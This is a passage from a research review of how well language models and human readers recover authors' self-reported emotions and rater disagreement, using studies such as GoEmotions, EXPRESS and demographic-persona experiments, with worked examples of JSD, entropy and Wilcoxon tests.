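Memory is an obvious weakness, since some of Li and colleagues' participants labelled posts that were months old. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* cites earlier findings that people looking back overestimate both their positive and their negative feelings, compared with what they reported at the time. However, *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* found that people's ratings of a past week correlated strongly with the average of their reports during it, at 0.85 for negative feelings and 0.91 for positive ones. The two results are compatible because people can all overestimate their feelings without changing who reports the better week. But recalling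 last week's general mood is much easier than recalling which of 28 emotions went into a post written months ago.

Li and colleagues asked which emotions the post expressed, but people do not always express what they feel. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger asked authors for both the main emotion they felt during the event and the main emotion they put into the post. The two differed in about 10% of cases, ranging from 2% of joyful posts to 15% of posts expressing disgust. When they differed, macro F1 fell by 0.25 for readers and 0.21 for the model. The researchers suggest that authors may express more socially acceptable emotions than the ones they had. Li and colleagues' scores do not measure how well models recover felt emotions, which are what a tool meant to detect distress needs to identify.

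Research on speech suggests how much harder that could be. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models trained on observers' ratings against speakers' own reports, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The models scored about 0.3 for valence and about 0 for activation (close to what EmoBank calls arousal). The valence score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the content was personally significant to the speaker, possibly because people show more of what they feel when the subject matters to them.

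How researchers collect self-reports also affects the results. In *Donate or Create?*, Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025) asked some participants to write a new post about an event that had caused a given emotion, and others to provide a real post about such an event. The new posts were longer and described more stereotypical events. The best untrained model working from text alone scored a macro F1 of 0.61 on the new posts and 0.45 on the real ones. ISEAR's descriptions were also written for researchers, so GPT-4's score on them probably overstates how well it would identify the feelings behind ordinary posts.

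These studies don't measure how consistently authors label their own posts. Li and colleagues compared outsiders with a single set of labels from each author. If authors relabelled their posts a month later and reached an F1 of only 0.6 against their first labels, a model at 0.40 would be much closer to the practical ceiling than it looks, whereas if they reached 0.95, the model would be missing most of what there is to find. A repeat labelling would take little effort and would make every score in this area easier to interpret.

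Until then, the finding that models score higher than people is more trustworthy than the absolute scores. Noise in the authors' labels lowers both sets of scores, and there is no clear reason why it should favour the models. Self-report is still the best standard available for what an author felt or meant, but it is the wrong standard for some uses, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a moderator who wants to know how a post will come across to others needs readers' labels.

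### Emotion words that Reddit users wrote themselves

*Fluent but Unfeeling* uses emotions that authors named in their own posts, rather than asking them to look back. Shu and colleagues searched Reddit for phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word, then hid the word and asked models to supply it. In one post, the author had landed a film role and was afraid that the director would discover their lack of acting experience.

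The resulting dataset, EXPRESS, has about 33,700 passages averaging 259 words, with 251 different emotion words. The passages' writers chose these words themselves, with no list to pick from and no researcher watching. Shu and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and older models built to fill in missing words.

The strictest of several scoring methods required an answer to match the author's exact word. The others used a dictionary that records whether people associate a word with each of eight basic emotions and with positive or negative sentiment, which gives every word a profile of ten yes-or-no values. An answer could match the whole profile of the author's word, or earn partial credit through an F1 score over the ten values.

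| Model | Exact word | Whole profile | Profile F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 large | 0.051 | 0.097 | 0.434 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.264 | 0.338 | 0.675 |
| RoBERTa | 0.318 | 0.369 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.313 | 0.388 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4o, shown four similar posts with answers | 0.364 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
| Random profile | – | 0.001 | 0.322 |

Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference to GPT-4o's performance and made most of the others worse. On a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o did no better with the full text, which averaged 1,353 words, than with an extract about a quarter as long, so the rest of the post apparently didn't contain the information it lacked.

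Naming the exact word about a third of the time is quite good when there are 251 possible words, many of them near-synonyms. The most common errors of the three best chat models included "grateful" for "thankful" and "afraid" for "scared", which few researchers would count as misreading a person. RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019, matched GPT-4o on exact words. Shu and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's training in filling in blanks, which suggests that the test partly measures knowledge of how people usually phrase things.

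Some of the errors do matter for annotation. The models overused a few words, especially "anxious", "frustrated" and "overwhelmed", where authors had written "restless", "disheartened" or "irritated". They also used milder words, such as "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". A researcher counting emotions from such labels would find less variety and intensity than the authors expressed.

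The study's main gap is that no people tried to guess the hidden words. Li and colleagues' results suggest that people might well have scored lower than GPT-4o. The task is also harder than ordinary annotation in one respect, because annotators normally see the word that Shu and colleagues removed.

Three experts with doctorates in psychology or related fields judged 213 passages for which GPT-4o's word had a different profile from the author's, without knowing which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word 97 times and the author's 89 times, rated both equally good 5 times, and split three ways on 22. All three agreed on only 36% of the passages. In one passage, the author had felt "upset" that a friend was growing close to someone new, and GPT-4o had suggested "jealous".

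The experts' most common reason for choosing the author's word was that it fitted the other feelings described in the passage. Their most common reasons for choosing GPT-4o's were that it was more specific or closer to the textbook definition of the emotion. A dataset that records "jealous" where the author wrote "upset" replaces the author's account of the feeling with an interpretation of it, even though "jealous" may be the better term for that situation.

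## Whether models reproduce human disagreement about emotion

An author reporting their own emotion gives one answer per text, but most emotion datasets contain labels from several readers, who often disagree. Demszky and colleagues report that in GoEmotions, at least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but three or more did so on only 31%. Inoshita and colleagues applied a stricter test and found that all of a comment's raters chose the same emotion in just 13.6% of cases.

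A majority vote hides disagreement among raters. A comment that all three raters call annoyance gets the same label as one that two call annoyance and the third calls amusement. If models could reproduce the spread of opinion, researchers could find the divisive texts without paying several people to read everything. Inoshita and colleagues compared the spread of four models' answers with the spread of the raters' labels and found only a weak resemblance. Part of the mismatch comes from how they questioned the models, but a model's ordinary labels still seem to predict poorly where people will disagree.

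### What raters disagree about

Some disagreement has little to do with the text. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines the individual labels in GoEmotions and two other datasets. GoEmotions raters differed in how many labels they used. Most stayed close to the average number that others gave the same comments, but one gave nearly two more per comment. Raters also drew the boundaries between similar emotions differently. After accounting for how many labels they used overall, some often combined one pair, such as anger and annoyance, but kept another pair separate.

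Other disagreements arise because annotators interpret the same text differently. Öhman and colleagues had research assistants label *The Old Man and the Sea*. When one of the two main annotators chose fear, the other chose anticipation about one and a half times as often as usual, yet neither tended to choose both together. In BRIGHTER, a dataset that rates the strength of each emotion, annotators disagreed most over whether fear or anxiety was present, and least over whether anger was. Once they had recognised an emotion, they disagreed about its strength to a similar degree for every emotion.

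Öhman and colleagues warn that vote shares lose most of this information. Suppose two raters both mark one comment as anger and annoyance, but on another comment one marks only anger and the other only annoyance. They agree completely on the first comment and not at all on the second. If a researcher scales the shares to add up to one, as Inoshita and colleagues did, both comments become half anger and half annoyance.

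### Entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence

If four people read the sarcastic comment from earlier, two might label it amusement, one annoyance and one neutral. A model might label the same comment many times and choose amusement every time.

| | Readers (p) | Model (q) | Average of the two (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 0.50 | 1 | 0.750 |
| Annoyance | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Neutral | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

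Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Each label contributes its share times the base-2 logarithm of one over that share:

H(p) = 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits

The model's entropy is 0, because it always gives the same answer.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no label in common. It compares each distribution with the average of the two:

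JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The readers' sum is 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.75) + 2 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.125), or about 0.208. The model's sum is log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415. The JSD is the average of the two sums, about 0.31. Scoring against the majority label would count the model's answer for this comment as fully correct.

A model can also get the same JSD by giving two labels at once. If every reader says gratitude and the model always answers "gratitude, joy", the model's distribution is split evenly between the two labels. The JSD is again 0.31, and the model's entropy is 1 bit even though its answer never changed, so neither measure can distinguish giving different answers on different occasions from giving several labels at once.

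### Four models against the raters

Inoshita and colleagues drew 2,000 comments from GoEmotions: 500 on which the raters were unanimous, 1,000 with partial agreement and 500 with no shared label. They gave four models the list of 28 labels and collected 40 answers per comment from each model, ten at each of four temperature settings. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. They repeated the procedure on 2,000 EmoBank sentences, for a total of 640,000 answers.

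For comparison, they used SamLowe's *roberta-base-go_emotions*, a small RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions labels. The entropy correlation in the table measures how closely the ranking of comments by a model's entropy matches their ranking by the raters' entropy, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| | JSD, all comments | JSD, raters unanimous | JSD, no shared label | Entropy correlation |
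|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.448 | 0.654 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.644 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.567 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.10 | – | 0.471 |

GPT-5.4-mini's JSD was 0.448 even on the unanimous comments, where there was no disagreement to reproduce. Much of the overall gap must therefore come from models choosing different labels than humans did, or more of them, rather than from failing to capture divided opinion.

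Extra labels probably account for much of the gap between models and human raters. Summed over all 28 categories, the differences between model and human rates come to roughly 0.6 extra labels per comment for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for Llama, but only 0.1 for Qwen, which had the lowest JSD. The models' prompt encouraged extra labels by asking for all emotions that apply and allowing neutral only if the text expressed none, whereas raters had to leave out emotions they were unsure of. Rerunning the experiment with the raters' instructions would be a simple way to find out how much of the gap comes from this difference, but nobody seems to have done so.

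The entropy correlations have a similar problem. At temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so almost all of its entropy comes from listing several emotions at once. GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation was 0.216 at temperature zero and 0.228 with all 40 answers, so its weak correlation with human disagreement came almost entirely from the number of emotions it listed rather than from random variation between answers.

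Qwen labelled comments neutral far more often than the raters did. Because neutral is the most common label in the dataset, this could give it a low JSD even if it didn't reproduce the raters' judgments best. On EmoBank, its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, which gave it the smallest average error (0.41 points, against 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini) but also the weakest correlation with human valence ratings (0.49, against 0.67). Inoshita and colleagues make the same criticism and recommend against judging an annotator model by a single overall score.

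### How fair was the comparison with RoBERTa?

RoBERTa's lead is probably real but inflated. Inoshita and colleagues sampled their test comments from all of GoEmotions and do not mention excluding the ones RoBERTa was trained on. Its training data included 80% of the comments on which at least two raters agreed. If they did not exclude those comments, RoBERTa was trained on about 1,200 of the 2,000 test comments, including about 400 of the 500 unanimous ones, where it did best.

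RoBERTa's output format also helped, because it gives a probability for each of the 28 emotions. A single pass can assign a higher probability to annoyance and a lower one to amusement, whereas the large models had to name labels without probabilities.

Small trained models still did better in an independent comparison. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, reduced GoEmotions to three yes-or-no questions about whether a comment contains positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. For negative emotion, the predictions of a small model trained on raters' vote shares correlated at 0.53 with how divided the raters were, compared with at best 0.44 for a large model. The small model also did better on the other two questions.

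### Three raters are a noisy reference

Most GoEmotions comments have three raters, too few to show how readers in general would split. If half of all readers would call a comment amusement, a quarter annoyance and a quarter neutral, a model that reproduced those shares exactly would still get an average JSD of about 0.18 when compared with three readers drawn at random. Some of the 0.30 to 0.59 in the table is therefore noise from having so few raters.

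Entropy is especially hard to estimate from a few raters. If three raters each choose one label, it can take only three values: 0 bits when all agree, 0.92 when two do and 1.58 when none do. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) measured the effect on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on labels from three annotators per item gave 81% of the achievable improvement in matching the human distribution, but only 51% of the improvement in entropy correlation. Using twenty annotators raised the second figure to 89%. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of annotator polarisation improve little beyond about twenty annotators per item.

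The noise lowers every model's score, including RoBERTa's, so it cannot explain why RoBERTa did better than the others. Because of the noise, an entropy correlation of 0.47 may be closer to the practical limit than it looks. Having twenty raters label each of a few hundred comments would show where that limit is.

### Asking for the split directly

Forty answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from forty readers, because readers differ in background, mood and sense of humour, while temperature only adds randomness to a single system's output. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the answers as an estimate of the model's own leanings. Li and colleagues found that models tend to agree with each other more than people do, so using several models does not solve the problem.

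Ni and colleagues asked a model directly what share of annotators would say yes. They compared this with taking ten answers from the model and counting the yeses, across 120 matched settings that covered hate speech and chatbot preferences as well as emotion. Asking for the share came closer to the human figures in 92.5% of the settings and identified divisive texts better in 95%. Inoshita and colleagues' method therefore probably understates what their models could do.

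Ni and colleagues selected GoEmotions comments on which five raters had split three to two and measured how far each predicted share was from the true one. The best large-model settings were off by 0.16 to 0.18 on average, whereas always predicting one half would have been off by 0.10. More reasoning did not reliably help. Asking ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their estimates, but models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers usually did worse than ordinary ones on divisive texts. In a sample of outputs that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning-trained models mostly assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way.

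Neither study included the strongest models. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are their makers' cheaper models, and the other two in Inoshita and colleagues' study have only about eight billion parameters. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires training on the dataset, not a larger model, but their experiment does not establish this because it never varied size within a model family. Ni and colleagues did compare sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Larger models were better at identifying divisive texts in 73% of settings and at predicting the majority label in 87%. On the most evenly split texts, larger models did better in only 57% of settings. A current leading model would probably score better than those in the table, but it may improve more at predicting the majority label than at predicting disagreement.

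### Which emotions models get right

For each emotion, Inoshita and colleagues correlated the share of raters who chose it for a comment with the share of a model's answers that included it. The table shows the range of these correlations across the four models, next to Demszky and colleagues' kappa between two randomly chosen raters.

| Emotion | Models' correlation with raters | Kappa between two raters |
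|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.63–0.76 | 0.75 |
| Love | 0.51–0.66 | 0.56 |
| Admiration | 0.40–0.53 | 0.47 |
| Sadness | 0.35–0.39 | 0.34 |
| Annoyance | 0.27–0.32 | 0.19 |
| Approval | 0.10–0.15 | 0.19 |
| Realization | 0.06–0.18 | 0.16 |
| Nervousness | 0.06–0.13 | 0.14 |

Inoshita and colleagues attribute this gradient to wording. People who are grateful tend to write "thanks", but readers have to infer approval and realization from what the writer is doing. To test this, they gave each emotion a lexical transparency score that weights two measures equally. The first is how close in meaning the emotion's name is to the comments with that label, measured with a language model that turns text into numbers. The second is the share of those comments containing at least one word that a published dictionary links to the emotion. The score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the models' success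 across the 28 categories. The dictionary measure alone did not significantly predict success.

Another possible explanation is disagreement among the human raters. Ranking the 27 emotions by kappa (the human column) and by the models' average correlation gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, so models do badly mainly on the emotions that raters disagree about. This is partly unavoidable, because no model can closely follow labels on which the raters hardly agree.

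The two explanations overlap. Demszky and colleagues found that human raters also agreed most on emotions with strong marker words, such as "thanks" for gratitude and "lol" for amusement, and agreed little on grief and nervousness, which have few such words. Under either explanation, a researcher can trust a model's gratitude labels more than its approval labels. But poor agreement on approval does not show that the model fails to understand something that people understand.

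### Too much disapproval

Three of the four models chose disapproval much more often than the raters did. The difference was 18 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27 for Llama. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also chose annoyance about 10 points more often. Inoshita and colleagues report the same for Llama in their summary, but in their full table Llama's excess is 1 point for annoyance and about 13 points each for anger and disgust. Qwen's rates for negative emotions were close to the raters'.

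Claude Haiku 4.5 overused amusement almost as much as disapproval, so this was not purely a bias towards negative emotions. Models that add labels freely will add many negative ones to Reddit comments, where criticism is common.

Other kinds of text show a similar pattern. Greschner and Klinger (2024), in *Fearful Falcons and Angry Llamas*, had three Germans read each of 300 short arguments and report the strongest emotion it caused in them, if any. The emotion they reported most often was interest. Three models, including GPT-4o-mini, found most of the reported anger or fear but also assigned these emotions to many arguments that had caused neither. In *What About Emotions?* (2025), a study of app reviews, model labels for anger had high recall and very low precision.

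The arguments that GPT-4o-mini wrongly labeled as fear often contained words such as "cancer", "accident" or "explosion". Greschner and Klinger suggest that readers were not afraid because the danger was remote or hypothetical, as in an argument about sharks getting cancer. However, no argument made more than one of its three readers report fear, so every fear label in the reference came from a single reader. When readers agree this rarely, low precision is weak evidence about a model's quality.

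The models' labels depend heavily on the form of the question. About half of the arguments had caused some emotion in most readers. When GPT-4o-mini had to choose from a list of emotions or "no emotion", it chose an emotion for 92% of these, but it did so almost as often for the unemotional arguments. When asked only whether an argument contained emotion, it identified just 21% of the emotional ones. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models leaned negative compared with people when they had to choose between positive and negative, but showed no significant lean when they rated the same texts on a continuous scale. A count of negative emotions from one prompt may therefore partly reflect the form of the question.

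### Correcting the distributions afterwards

Researchers can use a set of human labels to adjust a model's output without retraining it. Inoshita and colleagues tried three corrections, fitting each on four-fifths of the comments and testing it on the rest. Temperature scaling uses a single learned number to make every distribution flatter or sharper. Bias correction subtracts the model's average excess for each emotion, such as 18 points for disapproval in GPT-5.4-mini. Isotonic regression learns a never-decreasing curve for each emotion that converts the model's rate into a human rate. If raters choose disapproval about 30% of the time on comments where the model's rate is 80%, the curve converts 80% to about 30%.

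| JSD | No correction | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the gap by 12 to 14% for three models but widened it for Qwen, which had less systematic bias to remove. Even for those three, only 62 to 64% of comments improved. These corrections mostly correct totals across a dataset. Subtracting 18 points of disapproval from every comment, for example, makes the overall count more accurate but doesn't identify which comments people would disagree about.

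Inoshita and colleagues advise against relying on a model alone for any emotion where its correlation with human raters is below 0.3. By that rule, GPT-5.4-mini could label 12 of the 28 categories without human checks. The rule is sensible, although it will also exclude emotions that are hard for everyone to label.

### Finer distinctions inside the models

A model's answer may leave out distinctions that the model has computed. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) examined the internal representations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes from a text before answering, of seven open models. The texts were 36,308 GoEmotions comments with a single label each. When a program grouped the representations by similarity, without using the labels, the clearest division was into two groups, roughly positive and negative. Fear and nervousness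 overlapped strongly in every model.

Simple classifiers trained on the same representations recovered much more, with a macro F1 of 0.36 to 0.40 on the 28 labels. The six larger models scored only 0.23 to 0.29 when they chose from the list themselves. The representations therefore contain at least some of the finer distinctions, but the models do not fully use them in their answers. Some of the improvement must come from the classifiers learning GoEmotions raters' habits, as RoBERTa did. The models had between one and nine billion parameters, and larger ones may organise emotion differently.

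The models' coarse grouping may not be a defect, because people confuse some emotions too. Iyer and colleagues point out that human raters also agree poorly on nervousness. Anger and disgust overlapped more than usual in the models, and they were among the emotions that Öhman and colleagues' annotators most often confused. Iyer and colleagues left out comments with several labels, so they could not check whether the models blur the same emotions that people do.

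Internal representations might also help flag uncertain labels. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that three models' internal representations of emotions were arranged largely by valence and arousal, and used that arrangement to estimate how uncertain a model's emotion label was. But a model's uncertainty about its answer is different from disagreement among raters. As Ni and colleagues note, a model can correctly predict with high certainty that most raters will label a comment as annoyance, even when 40% of them choose another label.

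## Telling annotators and models who wrote the text

Some disagreement about short posts may arise because readers don't know who wrote them, so telling them might help. Li and colleagues put the writers' age, gender and race into the prompts of five language models, and the models' labels moved very slightly closer to the writers' own. Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026), in *Less Is More?*, gave people and models demographic details about the writers of ambiguous texts and found no overall improvement. Li and colleagues also found that people who shared a writer's background read that writer's emotions a little better, even without being told anything about the writer.

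### Annotators who shared the author's background

The table compares Li and colleagues' annotators who matched a post's author on all three attributes with those who differed on at least two. There were 399 annotators in all. The first three rows give scores for individual annotators, and the last three give scores for each three-annotator group's majority vote on each post. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if matching had no real effect.

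| | Matched | Differed on two or more | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean precision per annotator | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.052 |
| Mean recall per annotator | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.011 |
| Mean F1 per annotator | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.023 |
| Median precision of the vote | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.050 |
| Median recall of the vote | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| Median F1 of the vote | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.004 |

The medians make the gap look much larger than it is. With only a few labels per post, F1 can take only certain values, and it is zero when no label matches. If one group missed every emotion on 46% of posts and the other on 52%, the first group's median could be 0.29 while the second's was 0. The means differ by 0.02 and are a better guide to the size of the gap.

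Most of the advantage was in recall. Annotators were told to mark only emotions they were reasonably confident about, so people who shared the author's background may have felt sure enough to mark more. Their precision was no lower, which means the extra labels were about as accurate as the rest.

Li and colleagues had too few people in each subgroup to tell whether age, gender or race mattered most. Every author in the oldest group, aged 44 to 59, was White, so age and race partly overlap in their data. The comparison group excluded anyone who differed on only one attribute, so it was less similar to the authors than an ordinary pool of annotators would be. Recruiting matched annotators instead of whoever was available would therefore probably improve a project's results by less than 0.02.

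### A significant change with the same median

Li and colleagues had each model label every post again with its author's age, gender and race in the prompt. They then compared the five models' majority vote with the vote from the original prompts. F1 changed significantly (p = 0.0095), but the median was 0.40 both times.

Those two results are compatible because of how the test works. Li and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which subtracts each post's score without the profile from its score with the profile and drops the posts that did not change. It then ranks the remaining changes by size, ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks of the improvements and the declines separately. If the profile made no difference, the two sums should be about equal.

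Suppose that 579 of the 729 posts kept the same F1 score, 91 improved by 0.1 and 59 got worse by 0.1. The p-value would be about 0.009, close to the one Li and colleagues obtained, but the average F1 would rise by only (91 − 59) × 0.1 / 729, or about 0.004. Halving every change would halve that gain but leave the p-value the same, because the ranks of the changes would not move. The test measures how consistently the scores shift in one direction, and with hundreds of posts it can detect a shift far too small to matter.

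However, an unchanged median does not prove that the effect was small. Many posts probably score exactly 0.40 (for example, when the post's author chose two labels, the models chose three and only one matched), so a fair number could improve without moving the median. The full distributions of scores are better evidence, and Li and colleagues found that these were also similar. They conclude that the practical improvement was minimal.

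Precision changed more clearly than F1 (p < 0.001), while recall did not (p = 0.99). The most likely explanation is that the models gave slightly fewer wrong labels when they had the profile. They had been over-labelling, so almost anything that made them more cautious would have helped.

Li and colleagues compared only prompts with and without the real profile of the text's author, which leaves open whether the demographic details contributed to their small gain. A longer prompt can change a model's answers whatever the extra words are. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, a study of politeness and offensiveness, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem with placebo prompts, such as one telling the model that it was an annotator living in house number 5. A similar placebo giving the author's house number would show how much of Li and colleagues'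 gain came from age, gender and race.

The p-value is also probably too low. The test treats the 729 posts as independent, but they came from 123 people, and each person's posts all received the same profile. If a profile happened to suit one author, it could improve the annotations of about six posts at once.

The wording of the profile may matter too. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six common ways of signalling a persona's demographic group to seven models, on writing and advice tasks. The six sets of results were highly correlated overall but varied enough to change conclusions about differences between groups. An effect as small as the one in Li and colleagues' study might disappear or grow with another wording.

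### 250 ambiguous texts

For many ordinary posts, a profile of the author adds little. Someone who writes "thank you" is probably grateful at any age. Weber and colleagues had 500 annotators label 250 ambiguous texts, for which author information is more likely to matter. One group saw each text with demographic information about its author, and the other saw only the text.

The researchers checked whether annotators agreed more with each other and whether they agreed more with the gold label, the one treated as correct. Both checks are necessary because a profile could suggest the same stereotype to all the annotators, who would then agree more with each other without being right more often. Neither kind of agreement improved overall.

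This result is more informative than a similar one on ordinary posts would be, because readers needed help with these texts. But an improvement as small as the one Li and colleagues found in models could go unnoticed in 250 texts, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

The demographic information helped only with texts where it was unclear whether the emotion was positive or negative, possibly because a rough clue is enough to choose between two very different readings. For example, "The house is so quiet now" might express relief from the parent of a newborn and sadness from a parent whose children have moved out, and the author's age makes one situation more likely than the other. Choosing between annoyance and anger requires knowing about the event, and the author's age or gender doesn't provide that. This result comes from one subset of the texts and should be replicated before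 an annotation project relies on it.

Weber and colleagues also found that annotators identified the correct emotion more often when it fitted a gender stereotype. Readers who rely on stereotypes will tend to label a sad woman's text correctly and an angry woman's text incorrectly. A profile that encouraged this could change many individual labels without changing average accuracy, because the gains and losses would cancel out.

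But the texts could produce the same pattern. People may express an emotion more openly when others expect it of them, which would make stereotypical cases easier for any reader to label. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the same text to different people, telling some that a woman wrote it and others that a man did. If the labels changed with the stated gender, the stereotype would be coming from the readers.

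Readers can also make assumptions about an author when they have no profile. In *Says Who?* (2026), the same three researchers studied how people imagine the author of an argument, including the author's education and personality. Annotators tended to picture the author as similar to themselves when they agreed with the argument. A group that sees only the text may therefore be guessing at the author too, in which case a profile replaces one set of assumptions with another.

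In *Less Is More?*, Weber and colleagues prompted language models without labelled examples and got results similar to people's. Models therefore probably don't find much in a writer's profile that people miss. They may still use the profile differently, since four language models in *Says Who?* failed to reproduce people's impressions of the writers.

### Sharing a background and hearing about one

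A reader who shares an author's background may know the slang, recognise the joke or have been in the same situation, and can use this knowledge without consciously thinking about the author's age or race. Telling a reader that the author is a 25-year-old Black woman conveys her age, race and gender, but not this knowledge. A reader who lacks it can only rely on general beliefs about young Black women.

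One of the posts in Li and colleagues' study reads "I'm always turning train into facts, one way or another". Its author labelled it joy and optimism, while outsiders chose pride and annoyance, so they did not settle on whether the feeling was pleasant. A reader who knew the phrase could probably tell whether it was a boast or a complaint, but learning the author's age, gender and race would not explain it to someone who had never heard it.

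Sharing an author's background does not always help readers identify the author's emotions. Another author posted a list of imaginary internet searches about how to behave at a party, with hashtags about social anxiety, and reported embarrassment and nervousness. The outside label included nervousness but added amusement, confusion and optimism. A reader of the same age might understand every reference and still not know how much real anxiety was behind the jokes. This limit is consistent with the small advantage in Li and colleagues' data.

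Language models have no age or race to share with an author, but they are trained on writing from many groups and may already be able to interpret the author's slang. They can also find clues about the author in the post's words and images. The profile may therefore repeat what the model could already infer, which would be another reason for its small effect.

The clearest comparison would have matched and unmatched readers annotate the same posts and give half of each group a profile. If matched readers do better because of familiarity, a profile should do little to narrow the gap.

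### When an attribute carries information

Whether an attribute should change a label depends on how strongly it is related to the emotion once the reader has taken the words into account. For a post that could express sadness or anger, written by a woman, the rule is:

odds of sadness given text and gender = odds of sadness given text × r

Here r is the share of women among the authors of sad posts with such wording, divided by their share among the authors of angry posts with the same wording. If r is 1, knowing the author's gender doesn't help tell whether such a post is sad or angry.

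Suppose the wording alone makes sadness 30% likely and anger 70%, so the odds of sadness are 0.43. The table compares the result if the true r is 1.2 with the result if a reader or model behaves as though it were 4.

| | Odds of sadness | Probability of sadness | Label chosen | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relation, r = 1.2 | 0.51 | 34% | Anger | 66% |
| Stereotype, r = 4 | 1.71 | 63% | Sadness | 34% |

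The stereotype gets the direction of the relation between gender and sadness right, but it makes the label worse because it outweighs better evidence from the text. The true relation doesn't change the label in this case. With r at 1.2, gender changes the best guess only when the wording puts the probability of sadness between about 45% and 50%, and then the new label is barely more likely to be right than the old one. A real but weak relation can therefore have almost no effect on accuracy, much as Li and colleagues found.

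Some attributes are much more strongly related to the emotion because they determine what the author or reader has to gain or lose from the event. If a fan had posted EmoBank's headline about Italy beating France, the fan's nationality would be nearly enough to tell whether the feeling was pleasant. *Trust Me, I Can Convince You* (2026), a study of emotional reactions to arguments, gives a similar example about readers, in which a proposal to ban plastic bottles might frighten someone who works in the bottle industry. Knowing the person's gender would help little in either case, and knowing the author's nationality would help little with a post about a cancelled flight.

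A researcher could therefore include an attribute only where there is a specific reason to think it changes the meaning of the event. Adding age, gender and race to every prompt gives the model little useful information and many opportunities to apply a stereotype. It also requires researchers to collect personal data, or guess it from names and photographs, for a benefit that Li and colleagues could barely measure.

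Details about the situation are likely to help more, as authors' descriptions of the events did in Bagdon and colleagues' study. Information about the individual may also be more useful than information about the group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found this for readers. Models trained to predict particular annotators' judgements did much better with each annotator's identity than with age, gender, race and education. An author's earlier posts might help in the same way, by showing whether this person tends to say things like "I love morning classes" sincerely.

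Researchers who want to use profiles can test them on posts labelled by their own authors. They can run the model with no profiles, with the correct profiles, and with the same profiles shuffled among the authors. If the shuffled profiles raise the score as much as the correct ones, the improvement comes from the longer prompt. If the correct profiles do better, the attributes carry some information. The researchers should then separately score the posts that go against the stereotype, since an overall gain can hide a loss on those posts.

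## Telling the model the gender, nationality or age of the person who felt the emotion

Author profiles barely changed the labels in Li and colleagues' study. Experiencer personas can change them much more, because the model has to predict what a given kind of person would feel without being told how much gender or nationality matters. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) had five models answer as a man and as a woman. The models chose anger almost twice as often when answering as a man.

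The models were GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all long since replaced. The researchers gave each model 7,586 event descriptions from ISEAR and prompted it to name the main emotion it would feel. They ran each event six times per model, with a male and a female persona in each of three wordings. This produced 227,580 answers, and they kept the 212,936 that were a single word.

| Emotion | Answering as a man | Answering as a woman |
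|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

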